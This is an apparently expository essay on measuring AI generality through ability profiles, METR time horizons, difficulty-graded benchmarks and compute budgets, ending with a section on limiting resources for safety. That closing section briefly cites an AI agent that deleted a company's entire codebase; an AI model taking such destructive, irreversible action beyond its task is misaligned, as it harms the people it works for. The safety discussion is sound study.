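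Ratings run from 0, for no demand of that kind, to 5 or more. Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three example items per level. A language model rates each item using the rubric, and Zhou and colleagues checked how well its ratings agreed with human ones. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

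A tester then runs a model on all the items and plots its success against the demand level on each of the 18 scales, which gives 18 agent characteristic curves. Each curve yields one estimate of ability, in the same units as the demands, and the 18 estimates make up the model's *ability profile*. Unlike an ability score from item response theory, the profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test, because the demand levels come from the rubrics.

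Plotting a model's success rate against difficulty requires items at every level. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks have too few items at some levels of the ability they are meant to test, and that they also require other abilities. If most of the items that demand little arithmetic were obscure history questions, a model could fail them for lack of historical knowledge and seem to be bad at easy arithmetic.

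The profile can also be used to predict whether a model will succeed on a new item. In one of the paper's examples, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. Comparing averages would predict success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the item's average demand is 1.25.

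Zhou and colleagues predicted the success of 15 language models using *assessors*, separate programs that learn to predict a model's success from the ratings of the items. The assessors did better than predictors that worked from the text of the items, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not used to train them. Benchmark averages are much less useful for predicting success on individual items. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't help predict which of two AIME problems it will get right, even if one is very easy and the other very hard.

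Those 15 models are now old, but the result still matters for measuring generality. If ratings that people can understand predict failures on unfamiliar tasks, the failures aren't random. Some of the unevenness on a single difficulty scale may therefore come from combining several demands into one number. Suppose a model solves every logic item up to level 4 and every social understanding item up to level 2, and none above those levels. On a test with equal numbers of each, graded on one scale, it has a capability of 3 and a spread of 1, even though its curve on each separate scale is a perfect step.

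The unevenness remains, but it now appears as differences between the abilities in the profile rather than in the shape of the curve. To combine the abilities into one figure for generality, a tester would have to assume that level 3 in logic is as difficult as level 3 in social understanding, which a shared numbering doesn't guarantee.

The abilities can also improve separately. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that reason at length before answering were better at logic, mathematics and social understanding. This is some evidence that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is not a single underlying ability.

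### Many easy steps in one item

The scale for the amount of material is there because benchmark designers often make items harder by combining several easy questions into one. Suppose an item consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. It requires no more skill in arithmetic than a single addition, but a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this practice *amalgamation* and warn that it makes testers underestimate what a model can do.

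Measured by Levin complexity, ten additions are only a little harder than one. The program hardly changes, and running it takes ten times as many steps, which adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, to the difficulty. Going from ten to a hundred adds another 3.3, but the model's chance of getting all hundred right is only 0.6%. An agent that makes occasional mistakes can therefore appear to have a firm limit, and its curve will drop steeply enough to suggest high generality.

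METR tries to keep such items out of its tests. Its tasks are supposed to be coherent work that is hard to split into independent parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

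### Grading tasks by human time

To grade its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. Like new employees, these professionals know little about each project beforehand, so someone who already knew it would probably be faster.

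An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. With task length measured in doublings, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%, so H is the agent's *50% time horizon*. This is not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

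Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Generality can be calculated from METR's fitted curve, although METR doesn't do so. If we measure difficulty in doublings of human time, the curve is an agent characteristic curve, and its midpoint gives the capability. The spread is the standard deviation of the fall-off, which is π/(β√3) for a curve with slope β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so the spread was about 3 doublings, or a factor of eight in human time. If the same slope held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed on 80% of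 tasks that take people about five and a half hours, and on 86% of tasks that take a little over three hours.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every minute of human work carried the same small risk of a fatal mistake, the spread would be about 1.9 doublings, whatever the size of that risk. The measured curves are flatter than this would predict, so something besides length must affect which tasks an agent fails.

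The horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite. When models solve most of the tasks in a suite, the estimates depend more on how analysts fit the curve. After METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

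The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in them. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours would become 12 or 62. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

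### Why a long horizon is not breadth

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model with a two-hour horizon on them can't necessarily do other tasks that take a person two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and it has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

There are gaps within software too. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At least two thirds of the variation in its results therefore came from differences between tasks, not from luck.

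This could mean that GPT-5 had blind spots, or that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for GPT-5. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives some support to the second explanation. Fithian analysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily with each doubling elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

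The flat stretch also affects spread because it covers almost four doublings of human time. A curve that drops within it will look gradual on METR's scale, even if the agent's success falls sharply as the difficulty it actually faces rises.

METR's comparison across domains looks tidier because its main analysis leaves out some benchmarks. Among benchmarks with enough detail to fit a slope, METR excludes any for which more than half of the models have a slope (β) below 0.25, which corresponds to a spread of more than about 7 doublings, or a factor of over 150, in human time. The rule is sensible, because a horizon means little when success barely depends on task length. But it removes the cases in which agents are furthest from solving every task up to some length and none beyond it, so the remaining benchmarks are not evidence that human time orders tasks well in general.

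The November update added more open-ended work, including some that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

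I don't think this quite proves that models are specialists in checkable work, because it's hard to say how difficult the judgement tasks are compared with a 27-hour programming task. If the judgement tasks are harder, even a perfectly general agent would fail them first.

### Calculating generality from four levels

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) makes the calculation possible for agents of very different kinds. It has 37 tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, pushing boxes onto targets or collecting keys in the right order. Each task comes in easy, medium, hard and expert versions, and the harder versions have bigger grids, more objects or more rules. A program generates a new layout for every game. Every agent plays 25 games of each task at each level, a total of 3,700.

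The table covers four of the agents. Qwen3.5-4B is a small language model, and the fine-tuned agent is the same model after training on 250,000 moves made by programs written to solve these tasks. GPT-5 mini had no training on the tasks. PPO is a standard method of learning by trial and error, and the agent trained with it starts untrained and gets only the screen as input.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
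|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 | 1.79 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| PPO | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.42 |

The figures for the four levels are almost certainly scores on a scale where a random player gets 0 and a hand-written solver gets 1, although Berseth labels them as success rates. Each of the four agents' figures average to its overall score on that scale. PPO's figures, for example, average 0.287, while its plain success rate was 0.196.

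The last three columns treat the levels as equal steps, each one unit wide, so that easy runs from 0 to 1 and expert from 3 to 4. For PPO, the calculation is

Ψ = 0.606 + 0.277 + 0.160 + 0.104 = 1.147

M = 0.5 × 0.606 + 1.5 × 0.277 + 2.5 × 0.160 + 3.5 × 0.104 = 1.4825

S² = 2 × 1.4825 − 1.147² = 1.649

normalised generality = 1 − 1.649 / (1.147 × (4 − 1.147)) = 0.50

The equal steps between difficulty levels are an assumption. If each level were twice as wide as the one before, normalised generality would change to 0.37 for PPO, 0.20 for GPT-5 mini and 0.19 for the fine-tuned agent, but their order would stay the same.

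PPO scores as the most general agent even though the fine-tuned agent beats it at every level. More than half of PPO's capability comes from the easy level, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned agent. If the fine-tuned agent lost all its successes on hard and expert games, its normalised generality would rise from 0.29 to 0.75. This follows from the definition, but nobody choosing between the two agents would prefer PPO based on these figures.

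The PPO row also describes 148 networks rather than one agent, because Berseth trained a separate network for every task at every level. The tester chose the matching network each time, so each was tested only on the games it had been trained on. A single network that played one task perfectly at one level and failed everywhere else would have a capability of 1/37, or 0.027.

The fall in PPO's scores from easy to expert shows that the same two million steps of practice achieve less on harder games. It doesn't show one agent reaching its limit, because training starts with a new network at each level. The figure of 0.50 therefore describes how well a learning method works as difficulty increases. As with DQN on Atari, a general method produces networks that are not themselves general.

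GPT-5 mini is a single agent that plays all the games without practice, which is closer to what most people mean by "general". It also had the highest score, 0.437, in the category that includes working out new rules from demonstrations and coping with changes. The fine-tuned agent had the highest overall score but scored 0.350 in this category.

None of the four comes close to a step, since all of them lose at least a third of the available score on the easy level. This is probably partly due to the test. "Hard" is a setting in each game's generator, and nothing ensures that a hard version of one task is as difficult as a hard version of another. On hard games, three low-cost models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) solved a task about combining tools at least 96% of the time but never solved any of five reasoning tasks. If the tool task is easier, some of the measured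 spread comes from the difficulty labels.

The harness also gives the language models only the current position, with no record of earlier moves. A person playing under that rule would struggle with even the easy memory games. Berseth used cheaper models because testing the developers' strongest ones cost too much, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems now available.

### Failures on easy items

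*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), by several members of the ADeLe team, reports tests of successive versions of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. The tasks, such as addition and anagrams, were graded by how hard people expected them to be. The models did worse on harder items, but even the larger ones had no range of easy items on which people could fully trust them. Newer models were also more likely to give a wrong answer where older ones had avoided answering.

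Those models are several generations old, and the gap has since narrowed on text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions that need no more than high-school knowledge, many of them trick questions. The SimpleBench team has crossed out a statement on its website that people outperformed every model tested. The human average was 83.7%, from only nine people, so people also get some simple questions wrong.

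The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model must count how many coffee mugs in the foreground of an image have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so a model can't pass just because it happened to get one version right.

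Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions, the same five averaged 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least sometimes and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

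Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from small error rates compounding, as with the ten additions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score doesn't necessarily reveal a further weakness, but it is more useful to someone who wants to give a model the same simple job many times without checking its work.

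These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Models would probably make fewer errors on a random sample of equally easy questions. The test is good for finding failures and comparing models, but it doesn't measure the height of an agent characteristic curve at the easy end.

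Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. This looks more like a weakness in one kind of task than occasional slips. But each of the five best models solved every task family at least some of the time, so they don't seem to lack the necessary abilities altogether.

### Small error rates and the step-shaped curve

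On average, present systems solve easy items more often than hard ones. All four Agentick agents score lower at each successive level, and success on METR's tasks falls as the time humans need rises. But success on one item doesn't guarantee success on every easier one, as it would if success rates followed a perfect step. For example, GPT-5 always failed some software tasks that take humans no more time than others it always solved.

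Even a model without any such gaps would fall short of the ideal if it occasionally slipped. Suppose an agent gets 97% of items right up to some limit of difficulty c and none beyond it. Its spread is

S = c × √(0.97 × 0.03) ≈ 0.17c

When the agent's limit rises from 10 to 20, the spread doubles from 1.7 to 3.4 and generality halves, even though the agent is just as reliable and can do much more. A fixed rate of careless errors therefore lowers generality more as capability increases. Normalised generality, by contrast, is too insensitive to these errors. It stays at 0.97 in both cases if the test extends to twice the agent's limit.

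METR's curve can also miss failures on easy tasks, because its formula assumes that success approaches 100% on short enough tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a spread of 3 doublings, with difficulty counted from tasks that take a person one second. If it also failed a random 3% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved, its spread would rise to about 4.1 doublings, but its 50% horizon would fall by only about 7%, to about 25 hours.

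The step is still a useful standard, but a single figure for the distance from it doesn't show whether a system makes occasional slips or can't do certain kinds of task. Testers can find out by repeating items and reporting success on the easiest ones separately for each kind of task. They also have to decide how much a slip should count. The 70% threshold in the 2018 version of the measure would ignore a 3% error rate on easy items, while the plain average in the 2021 version would count it. The threshold suits users who can check an answer and try again, while the average is better for users who have to rely on the first answer.

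## Can generality be separated from the compute an agent is given?

Each curve in the last section describes an agent with a particular compute budget, and the same agent would have produced a different curve with a larger or smaller one. Levin's search, the brute-force algorithm described earlier, is the extreme case, because it is perfectly general at any budget and its capability depends only on the budget. With a real agent, it is harder to say how much of a result comes from the agent and how much from the compute it used.

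### What an agent can spend

A developer uses *training compute* once, before any test begins. The agent then uses *test-time compute* on each task, which testers usually measure in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The agent's harness may also give it memory and tools. Testers can express most of these resources as a monetary cost. In an interactive task, they can also count the agent's actions to measure how much experience it needed.

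An agent can often make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in programs that learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves and then searched ahead before each move. A program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

Two programs can therefore have the same success at every difficulty with very different compute budgets. The heavily trained program looks far more efficient if a tester counts only search, but wasteful if they count only training. A fair total depends on how many games the program will play, because search uses compute at every move.

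Testers can rarely calculate such a total because developers seldom publish their training compute. Many testers don't report test-time costs either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of well-known papers on agent benchmarks that found almost no information about these costs. Without a stated and matched budget, nobody can tell whether a better method or higher spending produced an improvement.

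### Twelve results for one model

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, shows how much these choices matter. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it responds. It used two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

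| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
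| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the standard harness, the model cost almost twice as much without reasoning as it did at maximum effort, and its score was little more than half as high. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the likely reason is that total cost depends on the number of moves as well as the cost of each. A model that has worked out the rules might finish a level in half as many moves as the human baseline, while one that hasn't may continue until ARC Prize stops it at five times the baseline, which is ten times as many moves. Reasoning could therefore make each move several times more expensive and still reduce the total.

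A weak run can also cost little, because a player who gets stuck on an early level never reaches the later ones. This may be why low effort cost less than no reasoning despite its lower score, but it doesn't explain why the score was lower.

With the provider's harness, reasoning effort made little difference. Even without reasoning, the model scored 34 percentage points higher than its best result with the standard harness, and it cost less. With the standard harness, it had mainly lacked access to its own earlier work. Across 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider's.

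No single budget figure describes Astra, since a run that cost about $38,000 could have scored either 17.5% or 59.3%. The dollar amounts in the table are what each run cost, not limits that ARC Prize set in advance. Anyone plotting Astra's success against difficulty has to specify the harness and the effort level, because each combination is in effect a different agent.

### Cheaper or dearer than a person?

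The comparison with people depends even more on the choice of resource. With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Measured in actions, it needs about half as much experience as a person.

People cost less per game than Astra. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 per game, about 27 times the basic fee. But people completed only 42% of their attempts on the public games. At that rate, each completed game would cost about $35, which reduces the ratio to about 10. The hidden games are harder, so the true ratio there is probably lower still.

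ARC Prize also estimates the energy a participant's brain uses. At 20 watts for 90 minutes and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game. By this measure, Astra costs about 500,000 times as much as a person.

ARC Prize considers brain energy a closer comparison with AI than participants' pay, but it compares the cost of electricity for a brain with the retail price of a model, which has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as power. A like-for-like comparison would need the amount of electricity Astra used. Both figures also leave out the model's training and the person's upbringing.

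### How each remedy can mislead

The simplest way to handle differences in spending is to give every agent the same budget. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) considers this adequate if scores level off at a fairly low cost. Otherwise, the result depends on which budget the tester chooses.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon, measured at 80% success rather than 50%, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit. The philosopher Toby Ord raises the related concern that if the cost of the longest tasks grows faster than their length, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending.

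AISI's explanation for the effect is that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the fewest tokens any tested agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. How steeply the tokens rise is unclear. AISI's fitted curve implies that a task 60 times longer needs at most about 60 times as many tokens, but its example of a one-minute task needing thousands of tokens and a one-hour task needing millions implies a much steeper rise.

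If the fitted curve is right, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times longer. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so something besides the budget must also have limited the models. If the steeper curve is right, the larger budget alone could explain nearly all of the growth.

A low limit can also make an agent look more general than it is. Suppose an agent with plenty of tokens solves half of its kinds of task up to difficulty 6 and the other half up to 12. Its capability is 9 and its spread is 3. If the same agent runs out of tokens on every task above difficulty 5, it solves everything up to 5 and nothing above, so its spread falls to 0 and its specialisation is hidden.

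The reverse can happen when equally difficult tasks need very different numbers of tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that, for agents on 500 software tasks, expert ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted token use. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A fixed token limit could therefore make an agent fail some easy tasks but leave it enough tokens for harder ones. This is compatible with AISI's result, which is based on the success that used the fewest tokens across all agents and so leaves out most wasted tokens.

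Plotting success against the budget avoids choosing a single limit, but the tester needs to distinguish what an agent may spend from what it does spend. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against actual cost and joins the points for each model at different effort levels. It describes these lines as typically flattening out as thinking time increases. Astra's line on the standard harness would mostly show higher scores at lower costs, but that wouldn't mean that cutting its budget makes it better at the games.

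METR also points out that a tester may get different curves from recording the score at each stage of one long run and from starting a separate run for each budget. An agent told it has a week may sensibly begin differently from one told it has a day. And the curves of two agents can cross, in which case neither agent is better at every budget.

Dividing the score by the cost gives a single ranking, but often a poor one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness called Polyphony that scored 19.8% on the public games for $115, and another called Tycho that scored 100% for $2,986. Polyphony earned five times as many points per dollar, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted the games solved. METR describes a more sensible alternative that makes the value judgement explicit, in which the evaluator decides how much a higher score is worth and then deducts the cost.

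Prices complicate this further, because they can change even when the agent does not. In the TasteVal study described below, a small adjustment that let a model reuse stored text more efficiently cut its cost about fivefold without changing its performance.

Counting actions avoids prices, but it ignores how much an agent computes between actions. In a more elaborate harness that let it run its own code, Astra wrote a maze solver and models of moving guards for one game, and used them to plan. An agent can try thousands of moves in such a model before making one in the game. A low action count therefore shows that the agent learned from little experience, but doesn't measure how much computation it needed.

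### Comparing whole budgets with people

In July, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget above which people achieve more than an agent given the same money. The budget covers tokens, experiments and labour, all measured in dollars. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents that METR ran at a total cost of over $10,000 had horizons between $0 and about $3,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a comparison based on tokens would have missed most of the spending.

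The expenditure horizon assumes that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern across tasks, where agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's longer horizons at higher budgets, since the tokens for a 14-hour task may still cost less than 14 hours of an expert's time. But once agents do better than people at every budget, their performance curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is no longer useful.

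### Fixing part of the system

Researchers can isolate one ability by holding the rest of the system constant. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for choosing and interpreting experiments in eight AI research tasks. The model being tested only proposes experiments. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single processor for up to 40 hours of computing time. Human experts worked with the same coding model under the same limits.

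The result is a *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) compared with the best expert attempt on each task.

The 40-hour limit covers experiments but not the tested model's own thinking. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5.0 increased its multiplier from 0.58 to 1.29, because the extra thinking let the model achieve more with the same experiments. So a multiplier of 2.30 means that the model needed less experimental compute than the expert, but it doesn't measure the efficiency of the whole system. The difference in cost was much larger, mostly because of the expert's pay. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an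 expert.

When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped after 10 hours, the models ranked in almost the same order as at 40 hours. This is good evidence that the differences between these models don't depend on one particular limit, but weaker evidence about generality, because the multipliers for individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude and the tasks have no common difficulty scale.

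*AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) declares a budget of processors, memory and time for each of its 16 tasks. On four of the five core tasks, agents built for the task succeeded 67–100% of the time, while general-purpose agents never succeeded. The paper concludes that general reasoning isn't enough for these tasks.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. The specialists contain hand-written rules for their tasks and, in some cases, ready access to the relevant documentation. If the general agents lacked the same information, the comparison tests preparation rather than specialisation. The general agents' complete failure on four very different tasks also suggests a basic problem, such as not knowing what format an answer should have. Each condition had only three runs, and for three of the four specialists the confidence interval runs from 0% to 100%. The abstract also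 gives the travel specialist a success rate of 100%, while the results table gives 83.3%.

The budgets did not affect the result either. The specialist for writing code took 2.84 seconds of an allowed 300, or about 1%, although the paper reports 95%. All the specialists stayed so far below their limits that the efficiency-adjusted scores equal the plain success rates. The formula for those scores would give partial credit to an agent that exceeded its budget, but according to the text, such an agent gets zero. Declaring a budget for every task is still a good idea. To compare specialists with generalists, a study would have to give both the same information and set limits low enough to affect the scores.

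### Does extra compute help everywhere?

If more compute only shifted an agent's whole curve to the right, it would raise capability and leave generality unchanged. Several recent studies have varied test-time compute and found uneven gains. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the new limit.

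| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit, in tokens | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

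HealthBench is the clearest case of a domain where more compute doesn't help, because a budget over 600 times larger made almost no difference. The small gains in software are less informative because those budgets were already large and less than doubled. By contrast, AISI found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software results by about 25%. The mathematics figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two extra solutions per model.

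AISI suggests that compute helps most when agents can check their own work, as they can in programming, mathematics and hacking. McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this by telling models whether each answer was correct and letting them try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is also a resource, and a doctor or lawyer using the model usually can't provide it.

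Extra compute can make an agent less general. Suppose an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 in both mathematics and medicine, with equally many tasks of each. If a larger budget raises its limit in mathematics to 7 and leaves its limit in medicine at 5, its capability rises from 5 to 6 and its spread from 0 to 1. The agent still solves every task it solved before, but its successes are harder to predict from difficulty alone.

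Gains from extra compute can also be uneven within one test. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) divided questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into three levels of difficulty. More compute raised accuracy from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones, but only marginally on easy ones. If we treat the levels as equal steps and assume that accuracy on easy questions stays at 95%, capability rises from 1.56 to 1.74 and spread from 0.72 to 0.80. If the whole improvement had gone to the medium questions, the spread would have fallen to 0.68.

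That calculation probably exaggerates the gain on hard questions, because the study sorted questions by how often a model solved them with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some will have ended up in the hard group through bad luck, and the model would do better on those at a second attempt even without more compute.

At very large budgets, each additional token brings a smaller gain. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using the Elo scale from chess to compare each system with itself at other budgets. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of 10 to 1. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the larger budget produces 10 of every 11 attempts across the two budgets and so has a 10 in 11 chance of producing the best one.

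Several of the agents improved faster than this at first, since they could learn from earlier attempts within a run. At larger budgets, each tenfold increase in budget helped them no more than it helped repeated sampling. They kept improving, but logarithmically, as Levin's search does. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models already produce more tokens on harder problems, and that longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better answer.

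Newer models seem to differ from older ones in more than efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and on three of them, significantly more of the gain came from harder tasks. Reductions in token use were less consistent. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A user who switches to a more capable model may therefore lose some abilities, which couldn't happen if both models were perfectly general.

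A tester can partly separate generality from compute by measuring success at each combination of difficulty and budget, which gives a capability and a spread for every budget. If the spread stays about the same as the budget grows, the tester can reasonably treat generality as a property of the agent and its harness. If the spread changes, as these results suggest it often will, any claim about generality has to include the budget.

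### Limiting resources to keep a general system safe

The 2021 paper that introduced the generality measure suggests that the link between resources and capability could be useful for safety, because developers could limit a general system's resources so that it handles a wide range of easy tasks but can't do anything very hard. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) call the range of difficulty in which a system behaves predictably a "safe area". They argue that a general assistant is easier to rely on because it works for all easy tasks, but warn that a system with too little capability is dangerous when people depend on it.

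The formula for spread gives this proposal some support. The area under an agent's curve that lies at least d units above its capability can't exceed S²/(2d). Suppose an agent has a capability of 5 and a spread of 1, and all the dangerous tasks have difficulties between 10 and 20. Averaged over that range, it can succeed on at most 1% of them. With a spread of 3, the limit is 9%. For a given capability, a more general system is therefore less likely to have an unexpected ability to do something very hard.

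A success rate of 1% may still be too high. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of task, the budget and the harness used in the test.

A more basic problem is that dangerous tasks aren't always hard. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate their ideas with a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into pits. They define difficulty as the chance that a randomly moving agent fails, so adding pits makes a grid both harder and more dangerous. In most real settings, danger and difficulty aren't linked this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions an AI agent that deleted a company's entire codebase in July 2025. Deleting files takes very little computation, so restricting the agent's permissions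 would have helped far more than limiting its tokens.

Resource limits work better against harmful tasks that are long. AISI has a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would have stopped all of them. It would also have stopped legitimate projects that need as many tokens, such as long programming jobs.

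Such a limit also needs regular revision, because newer models solve many of the same tasks with fewer tokens, and a limit that was safe for one model may not be safe for the next. The limit has to cover memory and tools as well, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 without any reasoning once its harness preserved its earlier work. If it left these out, a user could divide a long task into short sessions and pass notes between them.

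The Singapore Consensus also describes limiting generality itself, for example through *machine unlearning*, which tries to suppress particular abilities in a trained model. Unlearning targets only the dangerous tasks, so the system fails some tasks that are easier than others it can do. The measure would count these failures as a loss of generality, even though the developer intended them. If unlearning is robust, the change also stays with the model, whereas a limit on compute works only while whoever runs the model enforces it.
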